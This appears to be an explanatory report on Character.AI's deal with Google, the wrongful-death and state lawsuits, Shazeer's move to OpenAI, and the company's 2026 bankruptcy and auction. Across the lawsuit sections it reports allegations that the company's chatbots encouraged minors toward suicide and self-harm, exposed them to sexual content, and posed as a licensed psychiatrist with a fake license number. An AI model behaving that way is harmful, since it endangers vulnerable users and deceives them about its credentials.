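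The same month, the company hired an investment bank to look for financing or a buyer. Adam Dunayer of Houlihan Capital, the bank that took over in September 2026, described the results in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. According to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), the first bank approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which the company judged it could not act on. The parties praised the product and its devoted users, but told the company and the bank that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", meaning that a buyer or investor might have to bear a liability of unknown size.

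Dunayer was reporting what another bank had heard, and he wanted to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough because a long search had already failed. Companies that turn down an investment may also give a polite reason and keep their other doubts to themselves. The accounts showed that the app lost money even before legal costs. A large technology company might have fixed that by running the app on its own chips or selling more advertising around it, but it could not so easily limit claims from lawsuits still in progress. This makes the parties' stated reason believable, at least for the buyers best able to afford the app.

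The bidders' feedback, as Dunayer described it, did not mention the founders' departure or the lack of proprietary models, though both may have lowered the price bidders had in mind. The coding startup Windsurf found a buyer after losing its leaders in a similar deal with Google. Google hired Windsurf's top executives in July 2025 as part of a $2.4 billion licensing deal, and another startup, Cognition, then bought the rest of the company.

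The Google deal may also have hurt Character.AI's search for a buyer. After the buyout, the company still had no outside investors in 2026, so it had to pay for the search from its own cash and revenue. The first bank's engagement ended without a deal in August 2026, when the company was still losing $8–9 million a month.

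## Lawsuits over harm to minors, and how the deal drew Google in

In October 2024, less than three months after the Google deal, Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first of the lawsuits that later worried buyers. She sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had started using Character.AI in April 2023. He took his own life in February 2024, before the deal, while Shazeer and De Freitas were still running the company. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on the app's chatbots and that its design had contributed to his death. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) named Character Technologies, both founders, Google and Alphabet as defendants.

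A mother in Texas brought the second suit that autumn, over harm to her son. She said in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Google had knowingly helped develop Character.AI and now held licensing rights. Three more suits against both companies followed in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The plaintiffs in one suit wrote that the app's makers had "walked away a billion dollars richer."

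### Warnings before the deal

Google had kept LaMDA from the public in 2021 partly on safety grounds. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarizes Garcia's allegation that Google's employees had also raised the concern that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's replies. They might do so because they are used to language coming from someone who means it and can answer for it.

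The founders knew of these worries when they left. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) notes that both men had endorsed minimum safety objectives in the LaMDA paper of February 2022. It alleges that they launched Character.AI seven months later without finishing the work those objectives required. It also quotes an April 2023 interview in which Shazeer said large companies worried about products "that can say anything" and said his own plan was to "launch as fast as we can."

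In its investigation of the period before the deal, The Information reported that some Character.AI employees worried about how the company's products were affecting children. Perella blamed the new school year for slower growth in September 2024, in effect acknowledging that many users were of school age. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over.

In April 2024, four months before Google signed the deal, researchers at its DeepMind lab published a paper on the dangers of human-like chatbots. They warned that such bots could target minors and manipulate vulnerable users, according to Futurism's *On Deaf Ears*. The paper is evidence that people at Google understood the risks of such products, but weaker evidence that the executives who negotiated the deal knew of particular faults in Character.AI's app.

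### How Garcia tied Google and the founders to the app

Google did not run or sell Character.AI, so Garcia needed a legal route from the app to Google. She had two main ones.

One of Garcia's arguments was that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product can be liable if the part is defective and causes harm, or if the company plays a substantial role in building the part into the product and the combination is defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI at Google, and that the app could not have existed without the chips Google supplied through its cloud service.

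The other was aiding and abetting, which required Garcia to show that Character Technologies had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial help. Carelessly failing to notice the wrong would not be enough. Garcia's lawyers wrote that Google had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the chatbots, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025).

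According to the court's summary of the facts, Google received a convertible note from Character.AI in May 2023 in exchange for cloud services, and gave it up as part of the 2024 deal. At least some of the "convertible instruments" in Alphabet's accounts therefore predate the investment talks reported in November 2023, and Google may have received them more for computing capacity than for cash. Google held the note for most of the time that Garcia's son used the app.

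Garcia sued the founders personally. Neither had enough connection to Florida for its courts to have authority over him in the ordinary way, so her lawyers argued that the company was the founders' alter ego, meaning that they controlled it so completely, and used it so improperly, that a court should disregard the legal separation between the founders and the company. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, then returned to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company."

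Calling the company a "shell" is an exaggeration, because it kept most of its staff and users and ran the app for another two years. The reports on the founders' departure from Google also don't support the idea of a plan for them to return, since Google's chief executive had asked them to stay and they sought money from many other companies in 2023 and 2024. Garcia's account of the company's finances has more support, because most of Google's payment had gone to shareholders before she sued.

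### What the 2025 ruling allowed

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let almost all of the case proceed, including claims of negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case. At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the death or whether Google was liable for it.

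Conway reasoned that Google was not a component supplier if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. The component claim survived because Garcia alleged that Google had also contributed technology to the app's development and provided the infrastructure on which it depended.

On aiding and abetting, Conway reasoned that Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. She distinguished the case from *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that rejected a similar claim against social media companies whose services were open to everyone. Google's cloud services were different, she wrote, because they were available only to sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

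The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed to a weakness in the finding on knowledge, which rested on concerns from 2021. The judge could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done about them since. If Google believed that the startup had dealt with the problem, it did not have the knowledge that the law requires. The objection is serious because LaMDA was a research model that Google never released in that form, and knowing that it had risks does not establish knowing that another company's later app was defective. The component claim depended on a simpler factual question, whether the founders had taken anything from Google beyond what it had published. Access to the two companies' records might have settled that.

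The 2024 license played very little part in the claims that survived. Garcia's two main claims against Google concerned its research, its cloud services and its dealings with the startup before August 2024, so she could have made them even if Google had never paid the $2.7 billion. She also accused Google of unjust enrichment, arguing in part that it had benefited from access to models trained on users' conversations. Conway rejected that part because Florida law requires a direct benefit and this one had come through Character.AI. She let the claim continue only on the separate allegation that Google had access to user data, including the boy's.

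The deal made Google a more natural target for the lawsuits. It put the founders back on Google's payroll and gave the plaintiffs a simple story, that Google had kept its distance from a risky product and then bought the results. Google was also far better able to pay damages than Character.AI.

In its motion to dismiss, Google said that it had no control over Character Technologies or knowledge of its AI, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. After the ruling, a spokesperson called the two companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had designed or managed the app "or any component part of it," according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This appears to be accurate about who owned and ran the app, but it leaves out the cloud contract, the convertible note and the rehired founders. Given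 those ties, Google went too far in its other statement to Futurism, that the companies were "unrelated."

Conway made the founders wait 90 days before challenging the court's authority over them again, so that Garcia could gather evidence on the alter-ego argument. Garcia filed an amended complaint by the start of July 2025, with more detail on how Google had allegedly aided the startup, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

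### The settlement of January 2026

A court filing on January 7, 2026, disclosed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, both founders and Google before any jury heard her case. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The parties reached these agreements in principle through mediation, and Dawn reported that they still had to complete them and obtain court approval. By October 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) described Garcia's case as settled.

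The parties did not disclose the settlement terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. About a week later, Character.AI and the law center that had represented the families said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on youth safety.

Without the settlement's terms, it is unclear how much the settlement contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. If Character.AI paid a large share, it spent money it badly needed in its last year. If Google or the companies' insurers paid most of it, the cost to Character.AI may have been mainly legal fees. Google's participation does not show how much it paid, because a company in its position has good reasons to end a case over a child's death whether or not it expects to lose. The settlement also meant that no court would decide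 in these cases whether a company that supplies a chatbot startup with chips, and later licenses its models, shares responsibility for what the chatbots do.

### The under-18 restriction and the state suits

Character.AI changed its product for minors before the settlement. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would fully end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 24. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenarios between AI characters. The company called the steps "extraordinary" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

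The restriction removed the app's main function for a group that had helped make it popular. It should have reduced both the number of new claims and the audience that Anand needed for advertising, but it did not affect claims over earlier conversations.

Kentucky sued on January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement filing. It was the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its attorney general alleged that the app exposed minors to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, and that children could easily evade the new restriction by entering a false birthdate. Kentucky named the company and both founders as defendants, but not Google. The state based its case against the founders on what they had learned at Google, and argued that Google's refusal to release their chatbots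 was a warning they had ignored.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake Pennsylvania license number, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is in progress, to stop the bots from posing as professionals and giving medical advice. Keeping minors out of open-ended chats did not resolve this complaint, because such a bot can also mislead adults.

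Kentucky filed an unredacted version of its complaint on October 7, 2026, five days before the company filed for bankruptcy. The complaint described chats from 2025 in which bots allegedly encouraged users to harm or starve themselves. Horwitz cautioned that it was unclear how these chats came about.

### How the claims could put off buyers

The company's bank began looking for a buyer in August 2025, while the families' lawsuits were still open. The search failed even though the settlement had brought those cases close to an end in January 2026, which suggests that the lawsuits may not have been the only thing deterring buyers. Buyers may also have feared claims that nobody had filed yet, or the app's losses may have been reason enough to stay away.

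The cost of future claims was hard to estimate. Character.AI had served millions of minors since 2022, and the five settled cases covered only a handful of families. States could also sue, because a settlement with private plaintiffs does not bind them. Kentucky sought a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The company had no profits, but consumer-protection laws often set penalties for each violation, which could add up quickly for an app with millions of users. Other states could copy the complaint. By November 2026, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia were contesting the sale of the company's user data in bankruptcy court.

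Conway's ruling had also increased the legal risk for anyone who took over the app. Character.AI argued that the app was a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability, under which a plaintiff can win without proving that the maker was careless. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Other courts did not have to follow her, and she might have changed her view on fuller evidence, but in the meantime a buyer could not count on either defense to end a lawsuit early.

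A company that buys a startup's shares takes on all its liabilities. One that buys only the assets can often avoid old claims, though courts sometimes hold it responsible for them if it carries on the same business, and it is responsible for harm that occurs after it takes over. Making the app safer would have meant spending more on moderation and age checks, and probably losing users, in a business that was already losing money. Licensing the technology avoids most of these problems because the buyer does not have to run the app, which may help explain why Disney's opening bid was for a license.

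Financial investors had less to fear from the courts, since shareholders can normally lose no more than they put in. They would have worried that new money would go to lawyers and claimants. The lawsuit against Google was a more direct warning to cloud companies. Character.AI needed a partner to supply computing capacity, perhaps in return for a financial interest, and Google had done almost exactly that in May 2023. Two years later, a judge allowed a grieving parent to sue Google based on that relationship.

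### Whether safety became worse after the founders left

The lawsuits began after the founders left, but in the main case, Garcia's son used the app only while they were in charge. The harms alleged in that case therefore can't be explained by the company becoming careless without them. His conversations included one with a character presented as a licensed therapist, the same kind of character that Pennsylvania sued over in 2026.

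Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, also traces the problems to the company's earliest days. About three months after the deal, and shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism's reporters found many chatbots devoted to themes of suicide, and safeguards that often failed. Users had been creating characters since 2022, and so many harmful ones are unlikely to have appeared in those three months.

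Kentucky's examples from 2025 are better evidence against the founders' successors. They include a March 2025 email to the help center in which a user reported that a chatbot had become abusive and urged the user toward suicide. If the examples are genuine, serious failures continued at least seven months after the deal, when the company had already faced two lawsuits and an investigation by the Texas attorney general. The workforce also shrank by half that year, which probably made moderation harder, and the switch to open-weight models may have changed how the characters behaved, for better or worse. But there is no measure of how often harmful conversations happened before and after August 2024, so these examples cannot show that the app had become more dangerous.

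Most of the known safety measures came from the new management. It announced safety updates after Garcia's suit, ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025 and added further protections in 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behavior in Kentucky's complaint that October and could not, though one reporter's test is a small sample. Harrison Dupré calls the company's approach deeply reactive, and the largest changes did follow lawsuits. The founders might have acted under the same pressure, but they had left before the first suit.

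## What Google got, and Shazeer's departure in 2026

When Garcia filed her suit in October 2024, Shazeer had been back at Google for about two months. Google's public statements about the deal focused on the people it had hired. In August 2024, a spokesperson quoted by ThePrint said Google was "particularly thrilled to welcome back Noam", who was joining Google DeepMind's research team with "a small number of his colleagues". In May 2025, when the antitrust inquiry became public, Google told Fortune (2025) that it was excited to have talent from Character.AI.

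### The work on Gemini

Shazeer became a vice president of engineering in August 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, as cited by 9to5Google. That year Google also made him a co-lead of Gemini, its main family of AI models. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* lists Jeff Dean, one of Google's longest-serving engineers, and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind vice president, as the other two leads. Long's Chinese-language article *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* cites a report by The Information that Shazeer directed the pre-training of a new generation of Gemini models. Character.AI gave up pre-training after he left the company.

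Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, describe Shazeer as a key figure in helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* calls him a principal architect of the models. When he left, Google thanked him more vaguely for "meaningful contributions" over the years. Outsiders cannot separate his contribution from his colleagues', because Gemini already existed when he returned and he jointly led a large team with two other people.

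Gemini's results in this period were also mixed. By June 2026, its best models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026). Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and was aiming to release its successor in June. In those four months, Anthropic released two updates to its Claude Opus model and introduced a more powerful class of models. It would be unfair to give Shazeer sole credit for Gemini catching up with ChatGPT, or to blame him for its later slip. Large models take months to train and test, so some of the work he directed may have reached the public only after he left.

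Much less is known about the others. The Decoder reports that De Freitas and part of the research team returned to improve Google's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. De Freitas's current job is unclear. The June 2026 reports on Shazeer's move to OpenAI mention De Freitas only as the co-founder who returned in 2024, and they don't name any former Character.AI researchers who followed Shazeer. Most of the group may still be at Google, but there is no public count.

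### Whether Google used the license

Around the end of 2024, Google said in a statement to Futurism that it had not used Character.AI's models or technologies "in our products."

Google had an obvious motive to say this, because families were suing it on the theory that it had helped build the app. Futurism reported that they also alleged Google had used Character.AI as an arm's-length testing ground for human-like companion bots. But a false denial would have been risky while the plaintiffs were seeking access to Google's records, so the statement is probably accurate. It covers only products, and only up to the date it was made. Google's researchers could have studied the licensed models, or used techniques from them in a later version of Gemini, without contradicting it.

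The main evidence against Google's account is a 2026 interview in which Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said that the agreement had helped Google improve Gemini. He had joined the company ten months after the deal and could not see what Google did with the models. He may also have been thinking of the researchers, who certainly worked on Gemini. If the benefit came from their work, his account and Google's can both be true.

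There is no firm public evidence that Google used the licensed technology, and Google has denied putting it into products. Alphabet recorded $413 million of intangible assets, but that is an estimate of their value at the time of the deal and doesn't show whether Google used them. The license could have protected Google from trade-secret claims even if Google never ran the models.

### The move to OpenAI

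Shazeer announced on X on June 17, 2026, that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) quotes his post, which called it "a difficult decision to move on" and said he was proud of what he and his colleagues had built. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since the company began, and that he thought the 10-year wait would be worth it.

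OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, named Shazeer head of architecture research, according to Zimubang's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese account of the move. An architecture is the basic design of a model, and the transformer is one example. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, describes the job as research into methods of building models. Long reports that it covers both new architectures and further work on the transformer. The job may have attracted Shazeer partly because it is closer to the work that made him famous in 2017 than to running a flagship product line.

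Shazeer gave no public reason for leaving. Kahn considers money the simplest explanation, since OpenAI was preparing to go public and early shareholders might make a fortune. But he doubts it because Shazeer was already very rich. Another possibility is frustration with Google. Shazeer is the presumed author of an anonymous memo, written before his first departure, that criticized the company as bureaucratic and too averse to risk. Current and former DeepMind employees told Kahn that much of this was still true. Alphabet's defenders reply that a profitable company with billions of users can't take the risks a startup can.

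Long also relays a report that Shazeer's online posts had caused friction with some colleagues at DeepMind. In them, he questioned the existence of transgender people and accused employees concerned about Gaza of antisemitism. Neither Shazeer nor Google has linked these disputes to his departure.

The 2024 agreement required Shazeer to return to Google, according to Quartz (2026), but the reports do not specify for how long. Kahn presumes that any earn-out, a part of the payment that Shazeer would receive only if he stayed for a set period, had ended. Google had also been giving its top researchers stock options that vested, or became theirs to keep, faster than usual. Fast vesting makes an offer more attractive but gives the recipient less reason to stay later. Google could pay Shazeer to stay, but it had little legal power to stop him from joining OpenAI because California law voids nearly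 all agreements not to work for a competitor.

Other license-and-hire deals have had similar results. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler notes in *About Those "Hackquisitions"* that four of Adept's five co-founders had left Amazon within two years of its $330 million deal. He suggests that such deals may align incentives badly, which is plausible because founders who receive most of their reward at the start have less to lose by leaving.

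Google was also losing people it hadn't rehired through a deal with a startup. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein shapes, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop, and that Vinyals was going with him. All three Gemini leads had announced their departures within about two months. Google planned to invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, much as it had done for Character.AI.

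Nolan (2026) described a wider loss of researchers later that month in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Shazeer might well have left in 2026 even if Google had arranged his return differently.

### $123 million a month

Google paid $2.7 billion in August 2024, and Shazeer announced his departure about 22 months later. That is roughly $123 million a month, or about $4 million a day. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, makes the common complaint that Google paid all that money for "less than two years of service". His June article had incorrectly said less than one year.

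The arithmetic is right, but it counts the whole payment as the price of Shazeer, and Google also hired De Freitas and about 30 researchers. An equal split among 32 people would come to about $84 million each, or $3.8 million a month over the same period. That would understate Shazeer's share, since Google insisted on his return and not on everyone else's. His share lies between the two figures, probably much nearer the higher one. Any of his colleagues who are still at Google are still adding to what it got from the deal.

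Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. A total between $200 million and $900 million would work out at $9–41 million a month, not $123 million. At least part of the money was for his shares in Character.AI, which he had co-founded, rather than for his work at Google.

Google also received a license, but its value is probably about offset by that of the canceled convertible instruments, which the $2.7 billion leaves out. The estimated tax saving of $570 million makes a larger difference and would bring the net cost down to around $97 million a month, which is still a very large amount.

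A monthly rate is a poor way to price a research lead, whose work can remain useful for years after they leave. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists what the most sought-after researchers offer beyond the contents of their papers and code, including judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments. One good decision before a large training run can save months of computing or improve every model that follows. Researchers like Shazeer also attract other researchers, and their departure can have the opposite effect.

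Shazeer's career shows that an employee's value has little to do with length of service. He spent about two decades at Google before leaving in 2021, and "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper he co-wrote that introduced the transformer, probably mattered more than most of his other work there. Google kept using the transformer after he left. But it had also published the idea, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, so the company that pays for a valuable contribution does not always benefit most from it.

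For a company of Alphabet's size, the hire did not have to achieve much to pay for itself. Alphabet earned $26.3 billion in the quarter when it paid the $2.7 billion, which was about nine days' profit. Google recovered its money if better Gemini models eventually brought in that much extra profit or prevented the loss of that much to ChatGPT. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, and even Google would find it difficult to establish.

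Investors seemed to think losing Shazeer and Jumper mattered. Kahn reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after the two announced their moves, erasing well over $100 billion in market value. The fall reflected both departures, and markets were dropping worldwide around the same time, so it is a poor measure of Shazeer's worth. Morningstar's *Alphabet* advised clients to treat the lower price as a chance to buy, because Google still had its own chips, data centers and popular apps.

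Shazeer's short stay was still a loss for Google. He had been talking to Meta and other potential buyers in 2024, so part of what Google gained was keeping him away from its competitors, and that lasted only 22 months. Trade-secret law limits what he can take to OpenAI, but he knows which approaches worked on Gemini and which failed.

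## From Disney's hiring to the auction, September to December 2026

By September 2026 Character.AI was negotiating with Disney and one other party. The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company* reports that Disney had previously sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter. A committee of independent directors compared the two proposals. Rijo, who followed the case through its court filings, reports that the committee considered how likely each was to go through and whether the company could still run its platform safely afterward.

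On September 18 the company signed a transition services agreement with Disney, a contract in which one side provides services the other needs while a business or its staff changes hands. Disney was hiring the people who ran the app, so it probably agreed to let them keep doing some work for the company. The contract included an exclusivity and prepayment agreement, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that the company posted on its blog. Exclusivity usually means that a seller stops negotiating with anyone else for a set period. Disney paid $7.5 million of the $20 million total price before the bankruptcy.

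Disney also hired Character.AI's chief executive, Anand, and most of his staff. Of the company's 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs at Disney, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). When the company filed for bankruptcy, 18 people were still on the payroll, including six on the platform's safety team. It expected eight to stay until the end of the case. The company asked the court to release it from its New York office agreement and said it would probably shut down operations after a sale.

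The move was good for the employees, who could exchange shares in a failing company for a salary at a healthy one. It made the app harder to sell, because a buyer would get the software and the users but almost nobody who knew how to run it.

### The two license-and-hire deals compared

Like Google's deal, Disney's arrangement combined a license with a group hire.

| | Google, 2024 | Disney, 2026 |
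|---|---|---|
| Who left | Both founders and about 30 researchers | The chief executive and most other staff |
| Share of employees | About 19% | About 77% |
| License | Non-exclusive, to the language models of the time | Non-exclusive and perpetual, to some technology |
| Price | $2.7 billion | $20 million |
| Who benefits from the cash | Mostly shareholders | Creditors first |
| Employees left | About 140 | 18 |
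| Court approval | Not needed | Needed |

Google paid 135 times as much as Disney for about half as many people. Disney paid about $300,000 for each person it hired, and Google paid about $84 million. Both prices also covered a license, but that cannot explain so large a difference. Google was hiring a famous researcher whom other large companies wanted, while Disney was hiring a team that knew how to run an entertainment app, and that team's employer had few other choices.

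The licenses also cover different things. Google received finished language models. Disney's license covers code for training models and keeping them safe, but no finished models or user data, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). By 2026 anyone could download a good open-weight model, so the methods for turning one into an entertaining and reasonably safe character may have been worth more to Disney than Character.AI's finished models. Leaving out the models also helped Disney avoid the dispute over users' conversations, which Character.AI could use in training.

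The largest difference from the 2024 deal was who gained from the money. Most of the cash in 2024 had gone to shareholders. In 2026 the shareholders were the employees. Those who moved to Disney gained a job, but under bankruptcy law their shares would pay out only if money remained after the lawyers handling the case and everyone with a valid claim against the company had been paid in full.

Character.AI had run its app for two more years after Google's deal. After Disney's, it could barely run the app at all.

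### The bankruptcy filing

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on Monday, October 12, 2026. Knapp (2026) reported in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* that the company's stated purpose was to "facilitate a value-maximizing sale" of its assets. In the petition, which gives only broad ranges for a company's finances, it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50–100 million.

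The company filed for bankruptcy with about $59.4 million in the bank, enough to last about seven months at its recent losses of $8–9 million a month. Its board seems to have acted while the company could still pay for an orderly sale. A company that waits until its money runs out may have to switch off its servers before a buyer can take over.

The cash also suggests that the company kept more of Google's money in 2024 than the roughly $200 million estimated from its later spending. Adding the $59.4 million, less Disney's $7.5 million prepayment, raises the estimate to about $250 million, which is still less than a tenth of what Google paid.

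The 20 largest unsecured creditors, meaning those with no collateral to seize if they go unpaid, included Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which were both suing the company. Google reportedly had a trade claim (a supplier's unpaid bill) of about $4.1 million, most likely for cloud computing. That equals about two and a half weeks of the company's average compute spending in 2026, which is too little to have forced the filing.

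Insurers evidently paid some of the company's legal settlement costs. One of its motions lists reimbursement from insurers "for certain legal settlements" among the sources of money flowing into its main bank account. The motion does not give amounts or name the cases, so the cost of the January 2026 settlement to the company itself is still unknown.

### How the sale worked

A company in Chapter 11 can reorganize under a plan that its creditors vote on, but this often takes many months. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the company sell some or all of its assets more quickly, usually after an auction and with a judge's approval. The buyer normally receives the assets "free and clear", meaning that people with earlier claims on them must seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner.

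That protection was valuable to Character.AI because possible buyers had cited its legal risk during the earlier search. A court order could remove much of the risk created by past conversations, but not the risk from future ones.

The company began with a $20 million offer from Disney as the stalking horse bid, which sets the minimum for other bidders. Because the first bidder spends time and money examining the assets and may then lose to a rival who benefits from that work, the seller usually promises it a fee if someone else wins. Disney's fee was $700,000, or 3.5% of its price. A rival for the same assets had to offer at least $21.7 million, enough to cover Disney's price, the fee and another $1 million.

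Disney bid on one group of assets, and Character.AI could look for other bidders for the rest, including the app. On October 13, the day after the bankruptcy petition, Disney agreed to a contract with a closing deadline of December 17. Other buyers had about six weeks to come forward.

### What Disney's $20 million buys

Disney bid $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual license to certain intellectual property and for certain legal claims held by Character.AI. The bid did not cover the company itself, its app, its brand or its users' chats. The license would let Disney keep using the licensed property even if Character.AI sold the underlying technology to someone else.

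"Claims" here means the company's own rights to sue others. In bankruptcy these are assets, like its patents or furniture, and any money they bring in goes to its creditors. A buyer may want the claims in order to pursue them or to prevent anyone else from doing so, particularly if they are against the buyer itself or people who now work for it.

The proposed court order suggests that the second reason mattered to Disney. It includes a release, in which the company gives up its claims against Disney and the former employees Disney hired. The release covers everything from "the beginning of time" until the sale closes or the judge signs the order, whichever comes later, according to Rijo's *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (2026). "The beginning of time" is a common phrase in legal releases.

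Without the release, creditors might argue that Disney had damaged Character.AI by hiring most of its staff shortly before the auction, or that employees had taken trade secrets with them. There is no public evidence that such a claim would succeed, and the committee of independent directors would help Disney defend the process, but Disney would still rather avoid a lawsuit. The license also helps protect Disney because it lets the new hires keep using code they wrote at Character.AI.

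The order would also include an injunction against claims on Disney by litigants and government authorities, and bar attempts to treat Disney as the company's legal successor. Disney could fairly argue that it should not have to answer for the app's past, because it was not going to run the app. But it was also hiring most of the workforce and licensing part of the technology, which might lead an injured user's lawyer to call it a successor.

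A different kind of claim could arise from the Google deal. Bankruptcy law sometimes lets a company recover money it paid to shareholders if the payment left it unable to meet its debts. The federal limit is generally two years, and the August 2024 buyout took place about two years and two months before the petition. State laws often allow four years, but such cases are hard to win, and the company had operated for more than two years after the buyout. Public descriptions of the Disney sale do not mention such a claim.

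### The states object to the bidding rules

Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction rules on October 23, and eight more states joined them five days later. They argued that Disney would keep the staff it had hired, the $700,000 fee and legal protections even if another bidder won, according to Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026). The eight states called Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases."

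The states also objected to the minimum bid. They said a rival offer of between $15.2 million and $21.7 million would be too low to qualify, even though it would leave the company with more money than Disney's $20 million offer (Rijo, 2026, *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*). Disney's prepayment probably explains how an offer below $20 million could be worth more to the company. If Disney won, it would owe only another $12.5 million, while a rival would pay its whole price. The $15.2 million threshold would make sense if, when a rival won, the company had to pay Disney the $700,000 fee and return $2 million of the prepayment but could keep the remaining $5.5 million.

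By that arithmetic, the states had a good point about the minimum. They were less convincing when they described the bid as only a purchase of releases, because the code had real value to Disney, which had just hired the people who wrote it. But it had much less value to anyone else, since a rival would have had to outbid Disney for a license to software whose authors already worked for Disney.

The states' third complaint concerned the sale notice to creditors, which originally disclosed almost nothing about the protections Disney would receive. The states wanted the company to send a plain-language version to people with injury claims and post it on the platform. The notice mattered because judges can refuse to enforce a free-and-clear order against people who had no fair chance to object. On October 30 the company filed a new version that listed ten provisions of Disney's proposed order,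 and it posted the approved notice on its blog in November.

Judge Brendan Shannon indicated at a hearing on October 30 that he would overrule the objections, and on November 4 he signed the order setting the bidding rules for the auction. Whether Disney should receive its releases was a question for the later hearing on the sale.

### A buyer for the app

The company found an opening bidder for the rest of its assets on November 14, the last day the rules allowed. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). The bidder had been registered in Delaware the day before. Buyers often set up a new company for a single purchase so that any later claims reach only that company, but the first notice did not identify this one's owner. Faisal reports that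 the owner is Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

The offer covered the website and apps, the brand, nine patents, the company's advertising accounts, its AI models, and users' account information and chats. Smirks and Pangs would assume 55 of the company's contracts and pay any overdue amounts on them. If it lost the auction, it would receive $350,000, or 3.5% of its cash price, the same rate as Disney's fee.

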